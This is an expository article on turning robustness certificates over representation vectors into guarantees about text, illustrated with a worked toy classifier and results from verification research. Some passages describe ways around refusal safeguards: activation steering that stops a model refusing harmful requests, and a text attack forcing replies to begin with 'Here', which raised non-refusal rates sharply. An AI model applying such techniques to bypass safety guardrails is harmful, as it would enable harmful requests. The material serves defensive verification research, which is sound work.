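# Turning robustness certificates in representation space into guarantees about text

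## What a certificate states, and what a guarantee about text would need

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's decision stays the same for every input in a stated set. Much of the work on such proofs has concerned image classifiers, because an attacker can often change the label of a picture by altering its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Testing a classifier against known attacks shows only that those attacks fail, whereas a proof also covers inputs in the set that nobody has tried. A synonym or a typing error can similarly change a text classifier's output, and if the classifier screens prompts for a language model, the change may let a harmful request through. But most proof techniques apply to continuous vectors, while users and attackers supply text. A proof about vectors becomes a guarantee about text only under a condition that is often hard to meet.

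### From text to a decision

Before a language model computes anything, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Training the tokenizer starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary entry. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. A common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several.

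The model then looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers updates these vectors, mixing in information from other positions, and the vectors that come out of a layer are its hidden states. To classify the text, the model passes a vector that represents all of it, often the last layer's hidden state at the final token, to a head, which turns it into a decision. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts. These classifiers use a very simple head, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, adds a constant, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with a threshold.

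The encoder, E, is everything the model does up to the chosen vector, and the head, g, is everything after it. Researchers split the model at different points. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, split it directly after the embedding table, so E is a lookup and g is the rest of the network. Kezins and colleagues split it near the end, so E is an entire transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and g is one line of arithmetic. A late split makes the head easier to prove things about than an early one does, but it makes the encoder harder to describe.

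A toy example makes the definitions concrete. Suppose that representation space has two dimensions and that E sends four texts to these points:

| Text | E(text) | z1 + z2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | 4.0 | positive |
| B | (2.6, 1.8) | 4.4 | positive |
| C | (1.4, 2.4) | 3.8 | positive |
| D | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | negative |

The head outputs "positive" when z1 + z2 is above 3.5. B and C are harmless rewordings of A, and D is an unrelated text.

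### Checking the allowed texts one by one

A guarantee about text needs an allowed set N(s), the texts an adversary may substitute for s. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, list a few similar words for each word of a film review and allow every combination of replacements. Huang and colleagues allow up to a fixed number of synonym swaps, or of typing errors that replace a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The choice of set is part of the claim, because a model that withstands synonym swaps may still fail on typing errors.

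In the toy example, N(A) is {A, B, C}. All three sums exceed 3.5, so A is robust. This is a complete proof about text, and it doesn't require a region of vectors or a way to map vectors back to text.

Checking every variant becomes impractical as the set grows. Huang and colleagues find 2,951 variants of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to three typing errors. In the same collection of film-review sentences, the largest allowed set has 206 members at one error, 21,116 at two and 1,436,026 at three, and each member requires a run of the model. Substituting words throughout a longer text produces far larger sets. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10^31 variants per film review and a maximum of 10^271. At a billion checks a second, the median review would take about 3 × 10^14 years.

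Sampling the set of allowed variants, or searching it with an attack, takes less computation than checking every variant but can miss failures. Huang and colleagues trained a character-level model on adversarial examples and measured 74.9% accuracy when a standard attack chose the typing errors. When they checked every allowed variant, accuracy fell to 25.8%. In the example sentence, changing "seen" to "sern" switched a normally trained model's label from negative, which was correct, to positive. The attack had not found this change.

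### Two statements and the condition that joins them

Enumeration is impractical for large sets, but a head is a function on vectors, and we can reason mathematically about infinitely many vectors at once. This works well for images because an image is already a vector of brightness values. The usual certificate covers a ball, meaning all vectors within some distance ε of the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by its full range of 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. Every point in the ball is an image that an attacker could submit (up to rounding and the limits of the brightness scale), so the ball is a reasonable description of the threat.

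A ball around an embedded sentence has no such meaning. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, so their vectors are scattered points, while the ball contains a continuum of vectors, almost none of which come from a text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, observe that the inverse of E is undefined at vectors that don't come from a text. They use "embedding gap" for this mismatch and for related ones, such as an encoder that places sentences with different meanings close together. Working directly with tokens is not a ready substitute, since Kezins and colleagues describe defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open problem.

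So there are two statements, and they range over different things:

| Certificate over vectors | Guarantee about text |
|---|---|
| for all z in R, g(z) = y | for all s′ in N(s), g(E(s′)) = y |

Let R be a region of representation space, y the decision, and E(N(s)) the set of vectors that the allowed texts produce. The certificate implies the guarantee for every head g exactly when E(N(s)) is a subset of R. If it is a subset, then E(s′) is in R for every allowed text s′, so g(E(s′)) = y. If some allowed text s′ lands outside R, the certificate does not constrain g at E(s′). Another head could agree with g everywhere in R and still output something else at that point, so the certificate alone cannot prove the guarantee.

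The toy example shows how a true certificate can leave out a relevant point. Let R be the half-plane where z1 + z2 is at least 3.9. The head outputs "positive" throughout R, which contains A and B but not C, whose sum is 3.8. The head also classifies C correctly, but the certificate over R does not guarantee this, since it would remain true if the head had a flaw at exactly (1.4, 2.4).

Containment allows R to be larger than necessary, and most methods rely on this. Huang and colleagues replace the exact set of embedded variants with a simpler shape that encloses it, and any proof over the larger shape also holds for the set inside. However, Jia and colleagues point out that a model may be robust to every allowed text even when the proof over the enclosing set fails. The failure may come from a vector that no allowed text produces, as it would in the toy example if R were large enough to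 include D.

A verifier is the program that attempts the proof, usually by searching for a counterexample, which is a vector in R that gets the wrong decision. If a counterexample exists, the verifier returns SAT. If none exists, it returns UNSAT, and this result is the certificate. A complete verifier always returns one of these two answers, while an incomplete one can also return "unknown" but scales to larger networks.

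Neither statement implies that y is the correct decision. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not the current label is correct. A classifier that gives every input the same label is certified at every input. If a filter wrongly passes a harmful prompt, there may be a valid proof that it also passes every rewording of that prompt.

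### Proving the statement about vectors

Bound propagation starts from a box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. The final limits enclose every output that inputs in the box can produce. The certificate holds if the lower limit for the score of label y exceeds the upper limits for the scores of all other labels. Xie and Alanwar (2026) use this criterion in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, but caution that their certificates apply to the network in exact real-number arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers.

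Randomized smoothing takes a different route and changes the classifier. To classify a vector z, the smoothed head adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to z and returns the class that g outputs most often under that noise. Suppose that g outputs the leading class with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed head then returns the same class for every vector closer to z, in Euclidean distance, than

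(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Among all two-class heads that output the leading class at z with probability at least pA under the noise, the one least likely to output it after a shift δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability for the leading class at z + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA.

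The toy head has a flat boundary, so the formula is easy to check. The distance from A to the line z1 + z2 = 3.5 is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. With σ = 0.5, noisy copies of A stay on the positive side with probability Φ(0.707), about 0.76, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.707, which is also about 0.354. Cohen and colleagues show that the two values agree for every two-class linear classifier. For other heads, the radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary.

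The theorem assumes nothing about g, so it applies to networks of any size. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed head, not to g. Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so practitioners estimate it from samples and accept a small probability of error. The noise must also suit the space where it is applied. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) smooths over tokens, so it masks them at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

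### Strings or token sequences

So far "text" has meant both the string a user types and the sequence of tokens the model receives. Every token sequence decodes to exactly one string, but a string can generally be split into tokens in many ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution". If the vocabulary contains the whole word, the tokenizer returns it as a single token, which is the canonical tokenization. The word can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into its ten letters. The number of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the string.

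Tokenizing the same text differently can change what a model does. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models random tokenizations of the questions in 20 benchmarks. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Steger and colleagues report a 29.8% fall in accuracy for a small Llama model trained on canonical tokens only. The effect also varies widely between splits. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token at a time, at 526 positions in twenty sentences, and measured how the probability of a fixed continuation changed in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model. The median split lowered that probability by about a tenth, and the worst divided it by more than 50.

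A claim therefore has to specify whether it covers strings or token sequences. If the deployed system always runs its own tokenizer, an attacker controls only the string, and N(s) needs to include only the canonical tokenization of each allowed string. If an attacker can submit tokens directly, as anyone running an open-weight model can, a guarantee for canonical sequences leaves most possible inputs uncovered. The number of edits also depends on whether they are counted in characters or tokens. With the vocabulary of Steger and colleagues, mistyping "revolution" as "revolutiom" changes one character but replaces one token with at least eight, so a proof that allows one token substitution would not cover that typing error.

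### Three operations called an inverse map

Going from vectors back to text can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in difficulty.

Decoding takes one vector and returns a text whose representation equals it or comes close. Its main use here is to turn a counterexample into a text witness, a text that gets the wrong decision. If no text produces the counterexample, exact decoding is impossible, and a text with a nearby representation may get the right decision. Kezins and colleagues argue that nobody can recover a prompt from a counterexample at the last hidden state, because that single vector compresses the entire prompt. They report SAT results without corresponding prompts.

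A preimage computation takes a region R and returns all the texts that E sends into it. Among the four toy texts, the half-plane where z1 + z2 is at least 3.9 has the preimage {A, B}. This operation would describe in words what a certificate covers. Decoding a few points of R cannot replace it, because a few examples cannot establish what else the region contains or leaves out.

Converting a radius into a budget takes a certified radius ε around E(s) and gives a number k, rather than a text, such that every text within k edits of s has a representation within ε of E(s). This requires a limit on how far one edit can move the representation, which is a property of E in the forward direction, from text to representation. The result is the containment condition in numerical form, where R is the ball of radius ε around E(s) and N(s) is the set of texts within k edits of s.

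Applying a positive certificate to a given text needs none of these operations. If the encoder output E(s′) lies in R, the decision is y. But once E(s′) has been computed, one could run g, which for an ordinary head gives the decision for that text without a certificate. The certificate is useful for texts that nobody has run, and identifying which of those it covers requires either proving that E(N(s)) lies inside R or describing the preimage of R. With a SAT result, the counterexample proves that the head fails somewhere in R, but only a text witness proves that a user could trigger the failure.

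## Why a certified region may contain no text but the original

In the toy example, A sits at (2, 2), and the head's decision boundary is 0.354 away. The head classifies every vector closer to A than that as positive, so a certificate for the ball of radius 0.354 around A is true. The nearest other text, B, is √(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.632 away, and C is 0.721 away. The ball therefore contains infinitely many vectors but no text except A, which a single run of the model had already classified.

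The ball stops short of B because it extends equally far in every direction. Its radius depends on the closest point of the boundary, (1.75, 1.75), even though neither rewording of A moves the vector toward that point. More generally, let ρ(s) be the distance from E(s) to the nearest vector that any other text produces. A certificate for a ball of radius ε around E(s) covers a second text only if ε is at least ρ(s). For a simple head, one line of arithmetic gives ε, but ρ(s) is a minimum over every text the model accepts, and nobody can search them all.

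### A finite set of points

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so its encoder can produce only a finite set of vectors, which has zero volume. If we draw a vector from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, the probability that some prompt produces exactly that vector is zero. This would be true even without the length limit, because the set of all token sequences is countable, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes, and countable sets also have zero volume. So when randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to E(s), almost every vector it evaluates is one that no user could produce.

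Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. There are 128,256^20, or about 10^102, possible prompts of 20 tokens. The volume of a ball grows with its radius raised to the number of dimensions, so halving the radius in 4,096 dimensions divides the volume by 2^4096, or about 10^1233. If 10^102 vectors, one for each prompt, were spread evenly through a ball, a ball of half the radius inside it would contain 10^−1131 of them on average. For the smaller ball to contain one vector on average, its radius would have to be about 94% of the larger ball's.

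Comparing volumes shows that almost every vector in a certified ball comes from no text, but it is a bad guide to whether the ball contains a second text. The estimate depends heavily on prompt length. There are about 10^5108 prompts of 1,000 tokens, and if their hidden states were spread evenly, a ball with 6% of the radius of the whole region would be expected to contain one. A bigger problem is that real hidden states are not spread evenly. Vectors scattered independently in hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so even nearest neighbours would be more than one vector length apart. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured much smaller distances in a small GPT-2 model. For the most crowded 1% of sampled prompts, the nearest neighbour was within about a fifth of the average vector length. A certified ball is also centred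 on a real text, and texts that share most of their tokens with it may lie much closer than a random vector would.

### Whether two texts can share a vector

If a second text produced exactly the vector E(s), then ρ(s) would be zero and every ball around E(s), however small, would cover both texts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in an idealized transformer this has probability zero. Their theorem is about decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and it takes the hidden state at the last token as the representation. It assumes the following:

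- The vocabulary and the context length are finite, and every block has at least one attention head.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around each point. This holds for smooth activation functions such as tanh and GELU. It also holds for LayerNorm, the step that rescales a vector to a standard length, as long as a small positive constant keeps the denominator away from zero.
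- The initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes finitely many gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Under these assumptions, with probability one over the initial parameters, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective, meaning that distinct prompts have distinct states.

The proof starts from two fixed prompts, s and s′. Let θ be the parameters, r(s; θ) the last-token state, and

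h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so we only need to find one θ that gives the two prompts different representations. If they differ in length or in their last token, we can set the parameters so that the network passes on only the last token's embedding and position. If they differ earlier, we can set one attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of sets with no volume also has no volume, so a randomly initialized network has no collisions with probability 1.

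Gradient descent steps have zero probability of moving the parameters into a collision. Each step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. The factor by which this step stretches or shrinks volume near θ is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot flatten a region with volume into one that has none. The parameters therefore still have a density after the step, and the same argument applies to each later step. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to training on batches of examples, however the batches are chosen.

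Real models depart from these assumptions. If two tokens have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other leaves the representation unchanged. Von Strauss points out that the analysis doesn't cover clipping, hard limits on the weights or low-precision updates, and that parameters in a computer lie on a finite grid, where arguments about volume no longer apply directly. The conclusion that different prompts have different states must also fail for long prompts, because there are more prompts than states. A state made of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65536 possible values, or about 10^19728. Llama-3.1 has more possible prompts than that at a length of 3,863 tokens, far below its context limit, so some of them must share a stored state. These collisions don't weaken a certificate, because the head gives both prompts the same decision.

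Injectivity implies that ρ(s) is positive, so a small enough ball around the original text's representation covers no other text. The theorem does not establish how small the ball must be.

### What sampled distances can and cannot bound

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10^−6, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distances they report are:

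| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

A separate comparison in the same paper lists 1.274 for Llama-3.1-8B's last layer at full precision, so 0.620 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The values increase with depth partly because hidden-state vectors get longer in later layers, as von Strauss found in Llama and Qwen models. A certified radius at one layer can't be compared with a distance measured at another.

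Suppose a certificate at Llama's last layer has a radius of 0.5. The table does not show that the ball contains only the original text. The 0.620 is the minimum over a sample, so it is only an upper limit on the smallest distance between any two prompts, which may be much smaller. Ruling out other texts in the ball would require a lower limit. The sample is also tiny compared with 10^102, and prompts drawn at random from large collections will include few near-copies of each other, such as the same article with one word changed.

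Nikolaou and colleagues tried to address this by searching around the most similar prompts. They took the ten prompts with the closest last-token states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs of results. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. This search is much denser, but it varies only the final token of ten prompts.

Closer pairs probably exist elsewhere. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that repeating a sequence's last token changes the last-token state by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance. They also asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string of ones, with and without an extra one at the end. At around 50 digits, the difference between the two final states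 was near the limit of the number format's precision. With varied digits, the states converged more slowly.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, object that standard models don't satisfy the assumption about position. They prove a related result that requires only that positional information is bounded. For every ε there is a δ such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's output distributions differ by at most ε. The same δ works at every length, so a long enough prompt has very many variants with nearly the same output. The theorem is about outputs rather than hidden states, and it gives no value for δ. In their experiments, changing one of 190 zeros never changed the next token in any model tested, and changes near the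 start of the sequence had almost no effect. One could start with edits of that kind when checking whether a ball around a long prompt contains no other text.

A true lower limit would be useful. Von Strauss defines a co-Lipschitz constant α, the least distance that the last-token state moves per changed token, over all pairs of prompts of equal length:

α = min over s ≠ s′ of ‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ / (number of positions where s and s′ differ).

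If α were known, a certificate could cover at most ε/α substitutions, because any prompt that differs from s in more positions would lie more than ε from E(s). But von Strauss estimates α as the 1st percentile over 50,000 random pairs, so some sampled pairs fall below the estimate, and unsampled pairs may fall further below it. The estimate also tends to shrink as prompts get longer, so the ball could contain texts that differ from s in more positions.

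Rounding the hidden states can remove the separation between texts. Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no collisions at 8 bits but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues instead stored the model's weights at lower precision and found no collisions even at 4 bits. The difference matters when certifying a compressed model, because rounding weights produces a new encoder with its own distances, while rounding states merges nearby vectors directly.

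### Steered states that no prompt produces

A counterexample from a verifier has the form E(s) + δ, a real hidden state plus some shift. Activation steering produces states of the same form by adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while the model runs. This changes the model's behaviour, for example to stop it from refusing harmful requests. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) examines whether any prompt could have produced the steered states. A map is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space, and the map from prompts to hidden states clearly isn't. It is harder to show that steering lands on points this map misses, and the paper does so for three kinds of vector.

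If a steering vector is drawn at random from a distribution with a density, the probability that the steered state equals any prompt's natural state is zero. The proof takes the function h from the injectivity theorem and adds the steering vector to one of its two states. The new function is still real-analytic, and it isn't zero everywhere because it equals h when the vector is zero.

Practitioners usually take the average hidden state over one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and subtract the average over a contrasting set, rather than using a random vector. The resulting vector depends on the model's parameters θ, so Mishra and colleagues treat it as another real-analytic function of θ and construct parameter values at which no match occurs. They assume that the prompts are not all the same length, and that neither set has a position where every prompt contains the same token.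 They consider these assumptions realistic, but chat templates end every prompt with the same tokens, so the proof would need a different construction for prompts that use them.

An adversary could also choose the vector so that a steered state equals another prompt's state at one position. With probability one, the two sequences of states then differ at the next position. This result is less relevant to a classifier that reads a single vector, because one match would be enough.

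Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. For each model, they steered ten harmful prompts away from refusal and ten other prompts towards an "evil" persona. They then searched for prompts that would produce the steered states, using SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt one token at a time. SIPIT recovered every prompt from its natural states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, sometimes with small errors, and running that prompt always produced unsteered behaviour.

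SIPIT considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer ones. They put between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests being answered in front of the test prompt. In the Llama model, 32 or 64 examples were often enough to overcome refusal. But the hidden states were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, so the longer prompts produced similar behaviour through different states.

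Even if no text produces the vector found as a counterexample, some text may cause the same bad decision in another way. Mishra and colleagues tested a simple text attack that forces the model's response to begin with the word "Here". On 572 harmful prompts, this raised the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers without a standard refusal phrase from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. On a version of the model trained to resist perturbed hidden states, the "Here" attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time. So a model that fails under a shift in representation space may or may not also fail under this text attack.

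The main limit of these theorems for certification is that they exclude only exact matches. A head usually makes the same decision for vectors that are very close together. If it misclassifies every vector within a distance η of the counterexample, any text whose representation falls within η is a text witness, even if it isn't an exact match. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states are to those of natural prompts. The experiments show large gaps for the prompts they tested, but they cannot rule out closer ones. The theory also doesn't cover quantized models, although a 4-bit Llama model gave similar results in the experiments.

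### Continuous inputs can reach almost anything

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard network blocks are surjective, meaning that every output vector has some input that produces it. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the proof allows any continuous vectors as input, including ones that are not the embedding of any token.

Their central result is about blocks that normalize the input, apply some continuous function f, and add the original input back, which is how most current transformers arrange their layers:

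g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x.

LayerNorm keeps LN(x) within a bounded region, so f(LN(x)) has norm at most some M. To reach a target y, we need an x with x + f(LN(x)) = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side, as a function of x, maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself has at least one fixed point, which here is an x we need. The argument also works for sequences of vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is surjective.

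Whether a block is surjective depends on its structure. Jiang and Haghtalab show that ordinary attention without the surrounding normalization and addition is not surjective for a substantial share of parameter settings, and neither are two-layer networks with ReLU or GELU activations. If LayerNorm is the last operation, its outputs also lie on a thin surface, because it fixes the length of the vector before a learned rescaling. Many models normalize the hidden state once more after the last block. A ball around a vector taken after that step consists almost entirely of vectors that even continuous inputs cannot produce.

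Before that final step, every vector in a certified ball can be produced by some continuous input. Jiang and Haghtalab chose GPT-2's input vectors freely and got its last layer to decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained. They say their theorems don't apply directly to attacks through prompts. Finding continuous inputs that reach a counterexample is therefore no evidence that a user could reach it with a prompt.

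Rounding input vectors to real tokens doesn't reliably produce usable text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained a soft prompt of 128 free input vectors to stand in for a hidden instruction to love a particular animal. They note that replacing each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token gives a largely unreadable string. Asking the model to put the vectors into words worked better, and combining this with a search over candidate sentences identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. But the resulting texts only approximate the instruction, and they don't produce the same vectors.

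### Certificates and counterexamples are affected differently

A proof over all of R also holds for the vectors in R that come from text, so vectors that correspond to no text cannot make a certificate unsound. However, if s is the only text in R, the certificate covers no other text. Vectors that correspond to no text can also make the proof fail even though every relevant text is safe.

Both problems occur in the toy example. A ball around A needs a radius of at least 0.721 to cover B and C. A verifier would return SAT for that ball, perhaps with the counterexample (1.7, 1.7), which is 0.424 from A and has a sum of 3.4, but no text produces this vector. With a radius below 0.354, the proof succeeds but covers only A. No ball around A can therefore certify either rewording, although the head classifies both correctly.

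A SAT answer, by contrast, may describe a failure that no text can trigger. But failing to find a text for the counterexample does not rule out a real failure, because the ball contains infinitely many misclassified vectors and the verifier returns only one. If the toy model also mapped some fifth text to (1.5, 1.6), that text would lie inside the larger ball and the head would classify it as negative, even if no text could be found for (1.7, 1.7).

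## Passing the whole set of allowed texts forward through the network

A certificate can cover any region R that contains the vectors of all the allowed texts, not only a ball. We can therefore start from those texts and draw R around them, without having to map any vector back to a sentence.

### From a list of substitutes to a box

Jia and colleagues used this approach for word substitutions. For each word, they list up to eight nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. They then use a language model to rule out substitutes that make the passage much less probable. The remaining candidates for position i and the original word form a set S(i). The allowed set N(s) contains every text that uses one word from S(i) at each position i.

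The classifier looks up a vector φ(w) for each word w. For each position i and coordinate j, the method records the smallest and largest values among the candidates:

ℓij = min over w in S(i) of φ(w)j,  uij = max over w in S(i) of φ(w)j.

These limits define a box at each position. Whichever allowed words an attacker chooses, each word's vector lies in the box for its position, so the boxes together contain the embeddings of every allowed text. A review with 100 replaceable words and nine candidates for each has more than 10^95 variants, but computing its boxes takes 900 look-ups.

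Interval bound propagation then carries the limits through the network, one operation at a time:

- An affine layer computes a·x + b from its input x. The output lies within r of μ, where μ = a·(ℓ + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − ℓ)/2. Here |a| is the vector of absolute weights.
- ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decreases as its input grows. Applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new ends.
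- For a product of two uncertain numbers, the limits are the smallest and largest of the four products of their end points.
- Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A weight is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits. The opposite choice gives the smallest weight.

The last step is a margin test. If a two-class model outputs "positive" for scores above zero, a lower limit on the score that is above zero proves that every allowed text gets that label. With more classes, bounding the difference between two scores directly usually gives a tighter result than comparing their separate limits.

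### A spurious counterexample

The toy encoder maps a whole text to one point, so the box here encloses the three texts A, B and C rather than the candidates for one word. Their first coordinates range from 1.4 to 2.6 and their second from 1.8 to 2.4. The margin is z1 + z2 − 3.5. Its value at the centre of the box is 2 + 2.1 − 3.5 = 0.6, and the half-width of its range is (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9, so the margin lies between −0.3 and 1.5. The test fails because the lower limit is negative.

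The worst corner of the box is (1.4, 1.8), which scores 3.2, below the threshold of 3.5. Yet all three texts pass, with C scoring lowest at 3.8. The corner combines C's first coordinate with B's second, and no allowed text has both. This makes it a spurious counterexample, which is a vector in R that gets the wrong decision but that no allowed text produces.

The head misclassifies about 6% of the box, but no text lies in that part. The triangle with corners A, B and C fills only a twelfth of the box. More coordinates can be mixed in many more ways. A box in 300 dimensions has 2^300 corners, about 10^90, even if it encloses only nine words.

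A proof can also fail because the computed output limits are wider than R's true range of outputs. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) call such failures false alarms in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. A complete verifier would eliminate them, but it would still return SAT for the toy box, because the box contains the counterexample (1.4, 1.8), which only a tighter region can remove.

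Drawing the box as late as possible helps. If we compute z1 + z2 for each text first and take limits afterwards, we get 3.8 to 4.4 and the test succeeds. Jia and colleagues similarly pass every candidate word through a learned layer before they draw the boxes. Their convolutional network then reached 72.5% certified accuracy on development data, compared with at most 52.2% when they drew the boxes earlier. Delaying the box only works until the model combines different words, because computing exact values after that would mean enumerating combinations again.

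### What training for the certificate achieved

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about a normally trained network, so Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss over the boxes. They began with boxes shrunk to single points and gradually enlarged them. They tested on film reviews from IMDB and on SNLI, where the model decides whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, the attacker could change only the second sentence.

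| Model | Training | Original texts | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | for the certificate | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 83% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | for the certificate | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The true accuracy against the worst allowed substitution lies between the last two columns. Training for the certificate narrows the gap between them to less than a point on IMDB, but lowers accuracy on unmodified reviews by eight points. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

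These results date from 2019 and concern small networks that read whole words. The guarantee is also only as meaningful as the substitution lists, which allow some texts that don't mean quite what the original did. In the published attack examples, "worst" becomes "toughest" and "bad" becomes "wicked". Giving all neighbouring words the same vector could avoid the need for proofs, but Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

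### Hulls, zonotopes and linear bounds

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. For A, B and C, it is the triangle with those points as corners. A linear function on a convex hull takes its minimum at one of the original points, so the lowest score on the triangle is 3.8 and the proof succeeds. The hull gives exact limits for the first affine layer, but computing them requires evaluating every candidate. Nonlinear layers then bend the hull into shapes that are hard to describe, so verification requires enclosures that take little compute to update.

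A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. This one contains all three toy texts:

(2, 2.1) + α1(0.3, −0.1) + α2(−0.3, 0.2).

The zonotope is a parallelogram with corners A, B, C and (2, 2.2). Changing α1 moves both coordinates together, so the zonotope preserves a relationship between them that a box discards. The score is 4.1 + 0.2α1 − 0.1α2, which is at least 3.8, so the proof succeeds. An affine layer transforms a zonotope exactly by acting on its centre and each generator. A nonlinear layer adds new generators to cover the approximation error, and verifiers eventually have to merge small generators to keep the number manageable.

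*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepT, a verifier that extends zonotopes to balls measured by Euclidean distance or by the sum of absolute changes. DeepT certified transformers on long word sequences in which each word could be swapped for any of its synonyms. Checking every variant individually would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long, so the allowed sets were much smaller than the median film review's 10^31 variants.

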